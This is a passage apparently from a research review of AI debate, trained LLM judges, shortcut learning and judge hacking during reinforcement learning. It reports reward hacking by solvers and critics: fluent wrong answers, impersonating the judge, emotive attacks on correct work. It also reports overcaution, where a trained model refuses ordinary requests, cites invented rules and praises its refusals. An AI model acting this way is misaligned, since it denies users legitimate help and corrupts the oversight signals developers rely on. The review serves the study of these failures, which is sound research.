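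Shao and colleagues later used the meta-verifier to label new proofs without experts. The judge assessed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every assessment that reported a flaw. If it confirmed enough of the assessments that gave the lowest grade, the proof received that grade. If it confirmed none of the reported flaws, the proof was labelled fully correct. They discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and they report that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The procedure can filter out invented flaws, but if every assessment misses a real one, the proof enters the training data as correct and the judge is trained to miss that flaw again.

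## Whether a trained judge learns shortcuts or transfers to new questions

Most of the judges described so far became more accurate with training, at least on new questions of the kind they had trained on. A developer might conclude that they learned to assess arguments and would judge just as well where nobody has labels. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. The labels track sound argument. The side with the correct answer usually argues better, so a label on the answer also serves as a label on the arguments.
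2. Training picks up this signal and not a cheaper one that predicts the labels about as well.
3. What the judge picks up still works on new subjects and against stronger debaters.

Accuracy on held-out questions from the same dataset can't establish the last two, because a shortcut that works on the training questions will usually work on the held-out ones too.

### Whether labels track sound argument

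Khan and colleagues' debaters were more persuasive when they defended the right answer, so on hidden stories the labels carry information about the arguments, but the side with the correct answer doesn't always argue better. Suppose it does in 85% of the training debates. A judge that always ruled for the better argument would then score 85%. A judge that also used prior knowledge of some answers might score 90%, so training on the labels would push the model towards using that knowledge too. A blind judge can reveal that answers are guessable without the speeches, but not that the trained judge is using some feature of the speeches other than their soundness.

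The 85% also depends on who is debating. If the debater with the wrong answer is much more skilled, the better-looking argument will more often be on the wrong side. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, Radhakrishnan found that the judge's accuracy depended heavily on the difference in skill between the honest and dishonest debaters. After 50 steps of training, the judge handled mismatched debaters notably better than before. This suggests that it had learned something besides how to recognise the more skilled debater, although all the debaters were versions of the model it had trained with.

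### BERT and the word "not"

The classic warning about cheap signals comes from a test that predates chatbots. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) built the test around warrants, the unstated assumptions that connect a reason to a claim. For example, "It is raining, so you should take an umbrella" assumes that getting wet is unpleasant. Each question gives a claim, a reason and two possible warrants, and the model must pick the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. The other warrant makes the same reason support the opposite claim. With R for the reason, C for the claim, W for the correct warrant and A for the alternative, this means

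R and W → C

R and A → not C

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, seemed to do very well on the test. Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, fine-tuned it on the 1,210 training questions 20 times, with a different random seed each time. The best run answered 77% of the questions correctly, and the median run 71%. In an earlier competition, only one system had scored above 60%. People averaged 80% without training in the task and 91% with it. Niven and Kao were suspicious of BERT's scores because many of the questions require knowledge of the world. For example, answering a question about whether Google is a harmful monopoly requires knowing at least that Google is a search engine.

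Niven and Kao found that the word "not" was a useful cue. It appeared in exactly one of the two warrants in 64% of all questions, and that warrant was correct in 61% of those cases. A judge that chose the warrant with "not" when only one had it, and guessed otherwise, would be right 57% of the time (0.64 × 0.61 + 0.36 × 0.5). On the test questions alone, the same rule would be right only about 52% of the time, so BERT must also have used other cues. They found weaker cues in common words such as "is", "do" and "are".

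Niven and Kao trained BERT on the warrants alone to measure the combined effect of the cues. Without a claim or a reason there is no argument to assess, yet the best run scored 71%. Some of this may come from choosing the warrant that is more plausible on its own, which takes knowledge of the world but still ignores the argument. Adding the reason raised the best score to 75%, and adding the claim instead raised it to 73%. Niven and Kao add these gains of four and two points to the 71% and conclude that cues account for the whole 77%. This sum is rough because it combines the best of 20 runs from separate experiments, and the average score fell with either addition.

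Their adversarial test set provides stronger evidence. For each question, they made a copy with the claim negated, which makes the other warrant correct. The reason and the wording of the two warrants stay the same. The test set contains both versions, as in this pair adapted from the umbrella example.

| | Original question | Adversarial copy |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | You should take an umbrella | You should not take an umbrella |
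| Reason | It is raining | It is raining |
| "Getting wet is unpleasant" | Correct | Wrong |
| "Getting wet is not unpleasant" | Wrong | Correct |

A judge that ignores the claim gives the same answer both times, whether it reads only the warrants or the reason as well, so it is right exactly once. When Niven and Kao trained BERT on the original questions and tested it on this set, its best run scored 53% and its average was 50%, the same as guessing.

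Adding such copies to the training data doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* reports that its neural models did no better than guessing when trained this way. BERT beat chance after Niven and Kao trained it on negated questions, but they attribute this to word patterns that link claims with warrants. They also observed that BERT relied less on "not" than simpler models did on the questions that were easiest for BERT. A more capable model can use subtler cues, so removing the obvious ones may not stop it from learning shortcuts.

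Later models can do much of this task without being trained on it. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) tested several open models on it as one of 46 tasks about arguments. With instructions alone, Llama-3.3-70B had a macro-F1 of 0.87 and Qwen3-32B had 0.85. With four solved examples in the prompt, they reached 0.91 and 0.88. Four examples are far too few to teach a cue that is right 61% of the time, so the models can't have reached these scores by learning label cues from the examples.

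However, Ajjour and colleagues used the original questions. *Evaluating Commonsense in Pre-trained Language Models* (2019) had treated the original and adversarial versions as two separate tests. The distinction still matters because the original questions have been public for years, so a newer model's training data may include them and their answers. On the adversarial version, a model that had only memorised which warrant goes with which reason would fall to 50%, while a model that uses the claim should keep most of its score.

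Even if the scores reflect real ability, picking a warrant is only part of assessing an argument. Llama-3.3-70B's best score was 0.51 when it had to name which of 13 fallacies a sentence contained. It tended to miss appeals to emotion when the sentence also had a logical structure to analyse.

BERT's failure is therefore weak evidence that a judge trained from a current model would learn only shortcuts. BERT could hardly have acquired the missing knowledge from 1,210 examples, so it could learn little besides cues. A current model starts with some ability to follow arguments, and fine-tuning can strengthen either that ability or a shortcut, depending on which reduces the loss more easily.

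Models can learn shortcuts from larger datasets too. Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, trained BERT and three similar models to recognise whether a sentence is an argument, using 17 datasets totalling about 345,000 sentences. Arguments and other sentences were very similar in length, readability and grammar but differed in their content words, so a model could learn that sentences about abortion tend to be arguments rather than how a claim and a reason fit together. The models did well on the datasets they had trained on and much worse on the others. Training on several datasets at once made them more robust, probably because a topic word that predicts the label in one dataset is less useful in another.

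### Fine-tuned judges on unfamiliar tests

Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) tested four fine-tuned judges on each other's test sets in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*. The judges had 7 or 13 billion parameters and rated responses to ordinary requests. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 or people supplied the training labels, which were either preferences between responses or scores for single responses. These labels track correctness only loosely, so the first premise was already doubtful for these judges.

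The table shows the percentage accuracy of the three judges trained to compare pairs and of GPT-4, which was only prompted. The LLMBar test has one set of ordinary pairs and four adversarial sets, in which the incorrect response looks better on the surface, for instance because it is longer or more fluent.

| Judge | JudgeLM's test | PandaLM's test | LLMBar, ordinary | LLMBar, four adversarial sets |
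|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | 82.4 | 68.2 | 62.0 | 23.1 to 46.8 |
| PandaLM | 66.4 | 69.0 | 59.0 | 16.5 to 42.6 |
| Auto-J | 77.8 | 72.2 | 70.0 | 20.9 to 46.8 |
| GPT-4 | 84.2 | 75.8 | 93.5 | 64.2 to 76.6 |

The judges transferred fairly well between the two ordinary test sets, and Auto-J beat PandaLM on PandaLM's own test. Changing the format lowered accuracy more than changing the test set did. The fourth judge, Prometheus, had learned to score one response at a time. When asked to compare two, it was right only 25% of the time on JudgeLM's test. Its accuracy rose to 54% when Huang and colleagues had it score each response separately and compared the scores.

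The adversarial results are the clearest sign of a shortcut. A judge picking at random would score about 50%, so scores near 20% mean that the judge systematically prefers something in the wrong responses. Huang and colleagues conclude that this is surface quality, but they don't report how the same models scored before fine-tuning, so the preference may already have been there.

Huang and colleagues argue that a fine-tuned judge is a task-specific classifier, which sorts one kind of input and has lost its more general abilities. To test this, they trained DeBERTa, a classifier about one-twentieth the size of the smaller judges, on the same data. It scored 81.3% on JudgeLM's test, compared with 82.4% for a 7-billion-parameter language model with the same training, and the two also scored about the same on PandaLM's test. DeBERTa fell far behind on Auto-J's test, possibly because it could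 read only 512 tokens. So a judge can score well on at least some of these tests without much ability to reason.

The trained models also made similar choices. On JudgeLM's test, the predictions of DeBERTa and the larger model matched with an F1 of 83, but each matched GPT-4's with an F1 of 65. GPT-4 was about as accurate as they were, so accuracy alone doesn't explain this difference. The two trained models had probably learned the same patterns from the training data.

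Fine-tuning also seems to have made the judges less responsive to instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked JudgeLM and PandaLM to reason before ruling, both kept to their usual output format. Adding solved examples to the prompt lowered JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82% to 69%. A developer who finds a bias in such a judge may therefore be unable to correct it with a better prompt.

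A judge's uncertainty can help a developer notice unfamiliar cases. Huang and colleagues used the entropy of the judge's output, averaged over its T words:

uncertainty = −(1/T) × Σₜ Σᵥ p(v at t) × ln p(v at t)

Here p(v at t) is the probability that the judge gives to vocabulary item v at position t. The value is low when the judge gives nearly all the probability to one item at each position. The researchers subtracted the same quantity for the model before fine-tuning, to isolate the confidence that came from training as a judge. They then sent the less confident half of the cases to GPT-4. Across four tests, average accuracy rose from 69.7% for JudgeLM alone to 77.5%, compared with 78.9% for GPT-4 alone. Sending a random half would be expected to give about 74.3%, so the uncertainty measure accounts for about 3 of the 8 points gained. This method works only if the judge is less confident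 in the cases it gets wrong and a more reliable judge is available for those cases.

The newest evidence is more encouraging, but mixed. Judges that learned to write their own assessments improved on tests whose questions differed from their training data. J1, for example, improved on JudgeBench. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' proof judge also improved on unfamiliar olympiad proofs, but hardly at all on the short solutions in ProcessBench.

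Ajjour and colleagues tested transfer across a wider range of tasks. They fine-tuned models on every task in their benchmark except the one used for testing. The table gives the macro-F1 of two models on two of the held-out tasks: detecting ad hominem arguments, which attack a person instead of a position, and rating an argument's quality as low, medium or high.

| Task and model | Instructions only | Four examples in the prompt | Trained on the other tasks | Trained on this task |
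|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ad hominem, Mistral-22B | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Ad hominem, Qwen3-32B | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Quality rating, Mistral-22B | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Quality rating, Qwen3-32B | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.39 |

Training on the other tasks improved Mistral-22B almost as much as training on the task itself, but it made Qwen3-32B perform worse than it did with only a prompt. The fine-tuned models ran at lower numerical precision, which might explain a drop from 0.83 to 0.80 but probably not one from 0.47 to 0.28. Transfer evidently depends on the model as well as the data.

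Mistral-22B's gains may also reflect less general skill than they suggest. Two of its training tasks used the same collection of forum arguments as the ad hominem task. Before training, the model chose the middle label in 83% of cases on the two rating tasks, so it may mainly have learned to use the whole scale. Ajjour and colleagues conclude that training transfers better to judging arguments than to writing or extracting them, but that transfer is limited overall.

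### From easy problems to hard ones

A judge meant for questions that people can't answer would have to be trained on easier ones that they can. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether this works in mathematics. They trained judges on solutions to problems from levels 1 to 3 of MATH, a set of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, mostly using labels on each step. The judges then scored solutions at every level. The researchers thought a judge might cope with harder problems than a solver with the same training, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one.

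The judge's scores served as weights in a vote. A language model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the answer with the highest total score won:

total for an answer = sum of the judge's scores for all solutions that reach it

If six solutions reach the answer 12 and the judge gives each a score of 0.2, their total is 1.2. Four solutions that reach 15 and score 0.6 each total 2.4, so 15 wins, although a majority vote would have chosen 12.

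Weighted votes beat plain majority votes, and Sun and colleagues report a larger advantage on harder problems. With weighted voting over 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set of 500 problems from all five levels. A plain majority vote over 256 solutions reached at most 46.0%. Part of that difference may come from the extra solutions, since going from 16 to 256 also helped.

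Their results on programming are easier to interpret. They trained a judge on introductory problems and had it choose the best of 16 programs for each harder problem. With the 34-billion-parameter models, a single random program solved 10 of the 300 interview-level problems (3.3%), while the judge's choice solved 32 (10.7%). On 100 competition problems, the number rose from zero to three. What the judge had learned clearly still helped on harder problems, though most of its choices failed.

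Sun and colleagues also used the judge to train a 7-billion-parameter solver, with much weaker results on hard problems. In the best run, the solver's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 34.0%. The reported percentages imply that the test set had 262 hard problems and 238 easy ones, and that the solver answered 23 more easy problems correctly but only 3 more hard ones. With another training algorithm, including the hard problems in training lowered the number of hard ones solved from 42 to 28. The solver's size could explain these weak results, because a small model may be unable to learn hard mathematics even from a reliable judge. But the gain is too small to show that the judge's scores were useful for hard problems.

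These experiments address only part of the third premise. Hard problems in MATH consist largely of the same kinds of steps as easy ones, and the model-written solutions were meant to be correct. A stronger debater arguing for a wrong answer chooses its steps to persuade the judge, so it could still mislead a judge that does well on harder questions.

### Training debaters against a frozen judge

Radhakrishnan proposed an experiment that would test new subjects and stronger debaters together:

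1. Collect several tasks with reliable answers, and train debaters and a judge on them together, as in the runs on hidden stories.
2. Confirm that the judge improves on held-out questions from those tasks.
3. Freeze the judge, so that its weights no longer change, and choose a new task that also has known answers.
4. Train debaters on the new task, rewarding them when they persuade the frozen judge. Preferably, these debaters don't share weights with the earlier ones.
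5. Use the known answers only to measure how often the judge is right.

The hope is that the frozen judge becomes reliable on a new subject once the debaters have learned to argue well about it. Freezing matters because if the judge kept learning from the new answers, its accuracy would show only that labels help. But because the judge doesn't change, the debaters also have time to find any shortcut it relies on, such as the turn of phrase that won debates in Anthropic's early runs.

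The experimenters would need to compare the judge's accuracy on the new task with that of a blind judge, an untrained copy reading the same debates as a baseline, and a copy fine-tuned on the new task as a ceiling. The performance gap recovered would measure the share of the possible improvement that had transferred. If the frozen judge scored 76%, the untrained copy 70% and the fine-tuned copy 80%, that share would be 60%. The experimenters should also plot the scores over the course of the debaters' training. A steady rise would be good evidence of transfer, whereas a rise followed by a fall would suggest that the debaters had found a weakness in the judge.

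A good result on a new task would mean more if that task differed greatly from the training task. In a debate about a story the judge cannot read, the judge does well to favour the side with more relevant verified quotations. This habit would carry over to other hidden stories but would not help in a debate about a physics problem that everyone can see. Radhakrishnan's team was exploring both kinds of task, those where the debaters have more information than the judge and those where they are more capable. Training on one kind and testing on the other would therefore be much harder than switching to new stories.

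Other experiments cover parts of this design. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters against a fixed judge, but on the same kind of story questions that the judge had learned from. Ajjour and colleagues tested models on tasks left out of their training, but with fixed texts that could not adapt to the models' weaknesses. In the proposed test, the judge would face both an unfamiliar subject and debaters that are learning to persuade it, as it would if a developer used it to train a new model.

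## Using a judge's verdicts as a training reward

When a developer trains a model on a judge's verdicts, the model writes answers, the judge rules on them, and training makes the kinds of answers the judge approves more common. The answers the judge sees therefore change as the model trains. A fixed test set can't show how accurately the judge will rule on the new answers, even if the test questions are hard and their labels are right.

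### How an accurate judge fails

Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems. On each of the other 40, it makes an obvious mistake 19 times out of 20, and otherwise writes a wrong answer so fluent that the judge accepts it. The judge makes no other errors. If the model attempts each problem once, the judge will typically grade 60 right answers, 38 obvious mistakes and 2 fluent wrong answers, so 98 of its 100 verdicts will be correct.

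Training on the judge's verdicts changes little on the 60 of 100 problems that the model can solve. On the other 40, only fluent wrong answers earn a reward, so the model learns to write one every time. The judge then approves all 100 answers, including 40 wrong ones, even though its weights haven't changed.

| | Right answers | Obvious mistakes | Fluent mistakes | Approved | Correct verdicts | MCC |
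|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 38 | 2 | 62 | 98 | 0.96 |
| After hacking the judge | 60 | 0 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| After learning to solve 30 more problems | 90 | 8 | 2 | 92 | 98 | 0.88 |

Researchers call this judge hacking. Its usual sign is that the reward rises while the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC, last column), which measures how well the judge's verdicts agree with the truth, falls. But the bottom row shows the same pattern in a model that has not exploited the judge. That model has learned to solve 30 of the problems it used to get obviously wrong, so the judge has few easy rejections left. Experimenters therefore also need to track how often the trained model is right. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) defines the signature of hacking as training that increases the reward while reducing correctness.

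### Training a critic alongside the solver

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a critic can prevent this. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights stayed fixed and which could solve 66.7% of the held-out problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises it.

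In the baseline, the judge read a solution and voted eight times on whether its final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, and the judge read its critique before voting. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The experimenters used the true answers only to measure progress, except in one comparison run that rewarded correct answers directly.

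Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined, while its reward kept rising and the judge's MCC fell steadily. With a critic, accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7% (compared with 77.3% in the run with true answers), and the judge's MCC took much longer to fall.

The peaks differ by only 2 points. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is higher, but concede that this is overconfident because they treated several solutions to the same problem as independent. They consider it more important that accuracy lasted. A developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, and so can't stop training then.

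Debate may have looked more stable partly because it trained more slowly. Its learning rate was a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the solver. The experimenters matched solvers and critics from different stages of training to see whether both were still learning. The critic clearly improved for about the first 25% of training and the solver for about the first 40%, but neither improved consistently after that. So debate training seems to have levelled off, although running the baseline at the lower learning rate would be a more direct check.

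The solutions also suggest that the critic made a difference. Without a critic, the solver began adding commentary written as if by the judge or an opponent, which appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With a critic, the solver still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed, but it did not start impersonating the judge or an opponent, and the judge kept checking solutions step by step.

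Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The solver then hacked it faster. Letting the solver rebut the critique helped this judge, bringing accuracy close to what the standard judge had reached with a critique alone. The standard judge did not benefit from the rebuttal. It is unclear why the rebuttal helped the weakened judge, because the extra text was often poor, with the critic inventing quotations and the solver replying with accusations.

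Two simpler changes made the results worse. When the judge chose between two solutions, the solver learned to exploit the judge faster, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. When the solver had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly.

Hacking also transferred to new problems more easily than mathematical skill did. The gap between rewards on training and held-out problems was much smaller when the rewards came from the judge than when they came from true answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes the same exploitable errors on many questions, while each problem requires its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable problems in a training set could affect a model's behaviour on many others.

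### Critics that exploit the judge

The critic can hack the judge too, since it gets more reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary runs the critic won by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised any excess. At 150 words, the critic used more bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated, though the solver's accuracy remained stable. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training with current models will lead the players to hack the judge unless developers restrict them.

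Instructions did not keep the critic honest. One version of the prompt told it to confirm correct solutions and raise only errors that changed the answer. Early in training it often conceded, but later it rarely did, and it ended up behaving just like a critic told to attack. The reward could also override bad instructions. A solver told to give wrong answers learned to ignore this and reached about the same peak accuracy as the others. (Being told to mislead is a mild test, because training could more easily remove an instruction than a learned habit.)

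To find out whether the critic could do better, the experimenters trained it separately on solutions from a frozen model, using the true answers. In one run, the critic was rewarded for classifying each solution correctly, and it learned to do so reasonably well. In the other, it was rewarded when the frozen judge reached the correct verdict, and it improved slowly. The critic could evidently tell good solutions from bad ones, so the difficulty was in convincing the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's verdicts were too noisy to learn from, or that the judge stuck too closely to its first assessment.

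*RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with openly available models. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters proposed and criticised solutions to the harder problems in MATH, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The solver became more accurate in every version. With this weak judge, the two debate versions did better than a solver without a critic but worse than one trained on true answers. With the Qwen3 model as judge, the versions did about equally well.

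In the longer of the two debate versions, where the critic had the last word, the weak judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps. In most of its new errors, the judge rejected a correct solution. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, sometimes after calling the same solution correct in its opening turn. The stronger judge's agreement with the truth also fell, but more slowly and by less.

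The solver kept improving even while the judge was rejecting its correct work, because training compares solutions to the same problem and only the difference in their rewards matters. If a judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still get a higher reward than average. Judge hacking by the critic therefore harms the solver less than hacking by the solver itself, as long as the judge still favours correct solutions somewhat. The critic's hacking would do more damage if a developer wanted to use the verdicts or critiques for anything else.

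Wells and colleagues blame the format, in which the critic always earns its reward by getting the solution rejected and also speaks last. Those features can't be the whole explanation, since Kenton and colleagues' critic had both in the main experiment and the judge remained reliable. Kenton and colleagues think the task matters. The Qwen3 model had already nearly mastered MATH, and Wells and colleagues had limited each piece of its output, including its private reasoning, to 768 tokens. That limit still allowed critiques of several hundred words, far more than 150, and the Llama judge was a weaker model. The preliminary runs without word limits failed in much the same way as Wells and colleagues' did, so the two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Wells and colleagues' results also come from a single random seed, and they spent more effort on the debate prompts than on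 those for the solver alone.

It is less clear whether the critic needs training. In *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) approximated training by generating many responses and keeping the ones that the judge scored highest. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters on coding, puzzles and formal proofs, further rounds of debate reduced judge hacking. But optimising the solver against a fixed critic worked about as well as optimising both. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, however, fixed critics did no better than no critic. Wells and colleagues point out that selecting from existing responses can't produce behaviour that a model almost never shows. The method may therefore underestimate both how much a critic gains from training and how far a solver can go in hacking the judge.

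### What sets the pace of hacking

Weakening the judge sped up hacking in the DeepMind experiments, but it made the judge both less accurate and further behind the solver, and either change could explain the result. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tried to separate these explanations. He trained two small Qwen2.5 solvers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. The judges had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and answered yes or no without reasoning first or seeing a reference answer. The study covered 12 combinations of solver and judge in 42 training runs.

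Wang set each judge's threshold at the start so that it accepted 80% of right answers, then measured how many more wrong answers it came to accept:

fooled fraction = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

Here F is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and F₀ is that share before training. The fraction is 0 if the judge accepts wrong answers no more often than before, and 1 if it accepts all of them.

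Nearly all the judges in this study were at least as large as the solver. If the gap between judge and solver determines how quickly the judge becomes unreliable, a judge further ahead of its solver should stay reliable for longer. The table shows the two comparisons Wang chose in advance to test this. AUC is the probability that the judge initially scores a random right answer above a random wrong one. The gap compares the judge's AUC with the solver's accuracy, and a larger number means the judge is further ahead.

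| Solver | Judge | AUC | Gap | Steps until half fooled | Fooled fraction late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.87 | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.81 | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead succumbed sooner and more completely. The judge with the higher AUC held out longer. Across all 12 combinations, the late fooled fraction had a correlation of −0.69 with AUC, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, and that interval included zero. But Wang calculated the gap from the AUC, so the two measures are closely related, and he concludes that 12 combinations can't formally separate them. Only one judge was smaller than its solver, and it solved the problems about equally well. The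 study therefore says little about a weak judge supervising a much stronger model. (Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and he reports checking the results.)

Training on these judges' verdicts did not detectably improve the solvers on held-out problems. The worst results came from a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge. The share of held-out answers it approved rose from 62% to 100%, while the 0.5B solver's accuracy fell from 33% to 2%. Training the 1.5B solver with the same recipe but with true answers in place of verdicts raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so its lack of improvement was due to the judge, not the recipe. The 0.5B solver gained too little from true answers to support the same conclusion.

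Most of the answers that fooled the judges were fluent solutions with ordinary mistakes. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures, and the solver works out each number correctly but adds them up to 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted this answer. The judge's model family mattered as well as its size. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the late fooled fraction for the 0.5B solver was 0.37 with Qwen2.5 as the judge, 0.67 with Llama and 0.85 with OLMo.

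Better judges also delayed hacking on open-ended medical and scientific questions. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two judges, GPT-4o-mini and gpt-oss-120b. GPT-4o-mini agreed with a reference panel of models on 76–82% of criteria, and gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92%. A model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200, while one trained with the stronger judge improved until the end of training. But the panel still rejected some of the criteria that the stronger judge newly credited.

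Training on an imperfect judge doesn't always lead to hacking. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), 150 steps of training on a model's verdicts raised the true score from 0.731 to 0.865. Two runs with an exact automatic score as the reward averaged 0.871. The paper argues that a solver exploits a judge's leniency towards some behaviour only if the solver can produce that behaviour. In the example with 100 problems, if the solver had never written a fluent mistake, training would have had no such mistakes to reinforce. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe to use as a reward, because that also depends on which of its errors the solver can find.

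### When a second judge is fooled too

When true answers are unavailable, developers may use a stronger judge to check whether the training judge is still reliable. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this on general user requests. They treated gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained other models for up to 1,200 steps, using the small judges' scores as the reward.

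The table shows how closely some of the small judges agreed with the reference judge on a fixed test, where 100 is perfect agreement. The last column shows the reference judge's scores for the models trained with the small judges' verdicts as the reward.

| Small judge | Agreement on the fixed test | Reference judge's later scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
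| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning without examples from the reference judge | 85.1 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 4B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, reasoning learned from the reference judge | 89.3 | Kept rising |

Agreement on the fixed test poorly predicted how well a judge worked as a training reward. The two 4-billion-parameter judges scored less than a point apart, but using them as rewards had opposite results. Larger judges without reasoning delayed the collapse but did not prevent it. Penalizing the trained model for drifting from the original did not prevent it either.

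The rising scores were misleading. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 outputs from a Llama model trained on the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the model refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it, and praised its own refusal. Changing the reference judge's instructions to target this pattern didn't help. On Arena-Hard-V2, a public test with GPT-4.1 as judge, the same model scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

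Here the reward and the reference scores rose together, so the usual sign of hacking was missing. The reasoning judges had learned from the reference judge's reasoning and plausibly picked up its weaknesses, so a trick that worked on the small judge would also work on the large one. Comparing judges with each other can therefore miss hacking that a person would notice on reading a few outputs. The trick also works on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so the result doesn't show whether other developers' models share the weakness.

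### Frozen and retrained judges

A frozen judge keeps its errors for as long as training lasts. The alternative is to retrain it on the arguments that currently fool it, as Radhakrishnan did by training judge and debaters together. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, studied this in detail at OpenAI. Their judge, which they call a verifier, gave each solution to a grade-school mathematics problem a score. A larger model, the prover, wrote solutions in one of two roles. Each round went as follows:

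1. They trained the judge on solutions from the original prover and those of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. They trained the prover on other problems. In its "helpful" role, it aimed for right solutions that the judge scored highly, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones that the judge scored highly.
3. They added the new solutions to the judge's training data, reset both models to their starting weights, and began again.

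Apart from a term that kept scores near zero, the judge's loss for a pair of solutions to the same problem was

loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^−(R − W))]

where R is its score for the right solution and W its score for the wrong one. If the scores are equal, the loss is 0.69, and if the right solution is 2 points ahead, it is 0.13. Each round therefore penalised the judge for the wrong solutions that had recently deceived it.

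To test the judge, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate provers solely to fool it. With each round, these provers needed more steps to succeed. A judge with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted them for at least 8,000 steps after a round of retraining, while a judge with a thousandth remained exploitable until the fourth round. Training became unstable with a judge ten times smaller than that. A judge as large as the prover did not become more robust either, perhaps because a prover of similar ability can anticipate its mistakes. Unsuitable training settings might also explain both the instability and the large judge's lack of improvement.

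The judge also improved less reliably when the experimenters gave the prover a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit its role. They suspect that helpful and sneaky solutions quickly diverged in style, which let the judge tell them apart without checking the mathematics. Retraining a judge on adversarial examples can therefore teach it a new shortcut if the examples are easy to recognise.

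The training also made solutions easier for people to check. Contractors given 45 seconds per solution judged the helpful prover's work more accurately in later rounds. They became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's errors, which had grown subtler, but this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A prover trained only on true answers solved more problems, but its solutions became largely unintelligible.

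This method needs true answers both to train the judge and to tell whether the prover has fulfilled its role. Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer with such answers could use them directly as the reward. They expect debate to scale better than repeatedly updating the judge, because the critic improves along with the solver. Like Arnesen and colleagues, they kept the judge frozen during debate training. This requires no labels at that stage, but only the opposing debater can then counter the judge's errors.

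As a compromise, a developer could label only a sample of the outputs. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proposes auditing some responses during training and using the labels to correct the direction of the updates, without retraining the judge. In contextual bandits, simplified problems in which a system makes one choice per situation, this reduced hacking and increased correctness. A developer could also use audited responses to retrain the judge or to decide when to stop training. Fine-tuning the judge is not a reliable defence on its own. Wang cites *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2026), which found that models could still hack more accurate judges of mathematics, especially fine-tuned ones. The audited responses would have to come from the model's current output, because older responses don't contain the errors it has learned more recently. The auditors would also have to recognise mistakes that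 the model has learned to hide from the judge.
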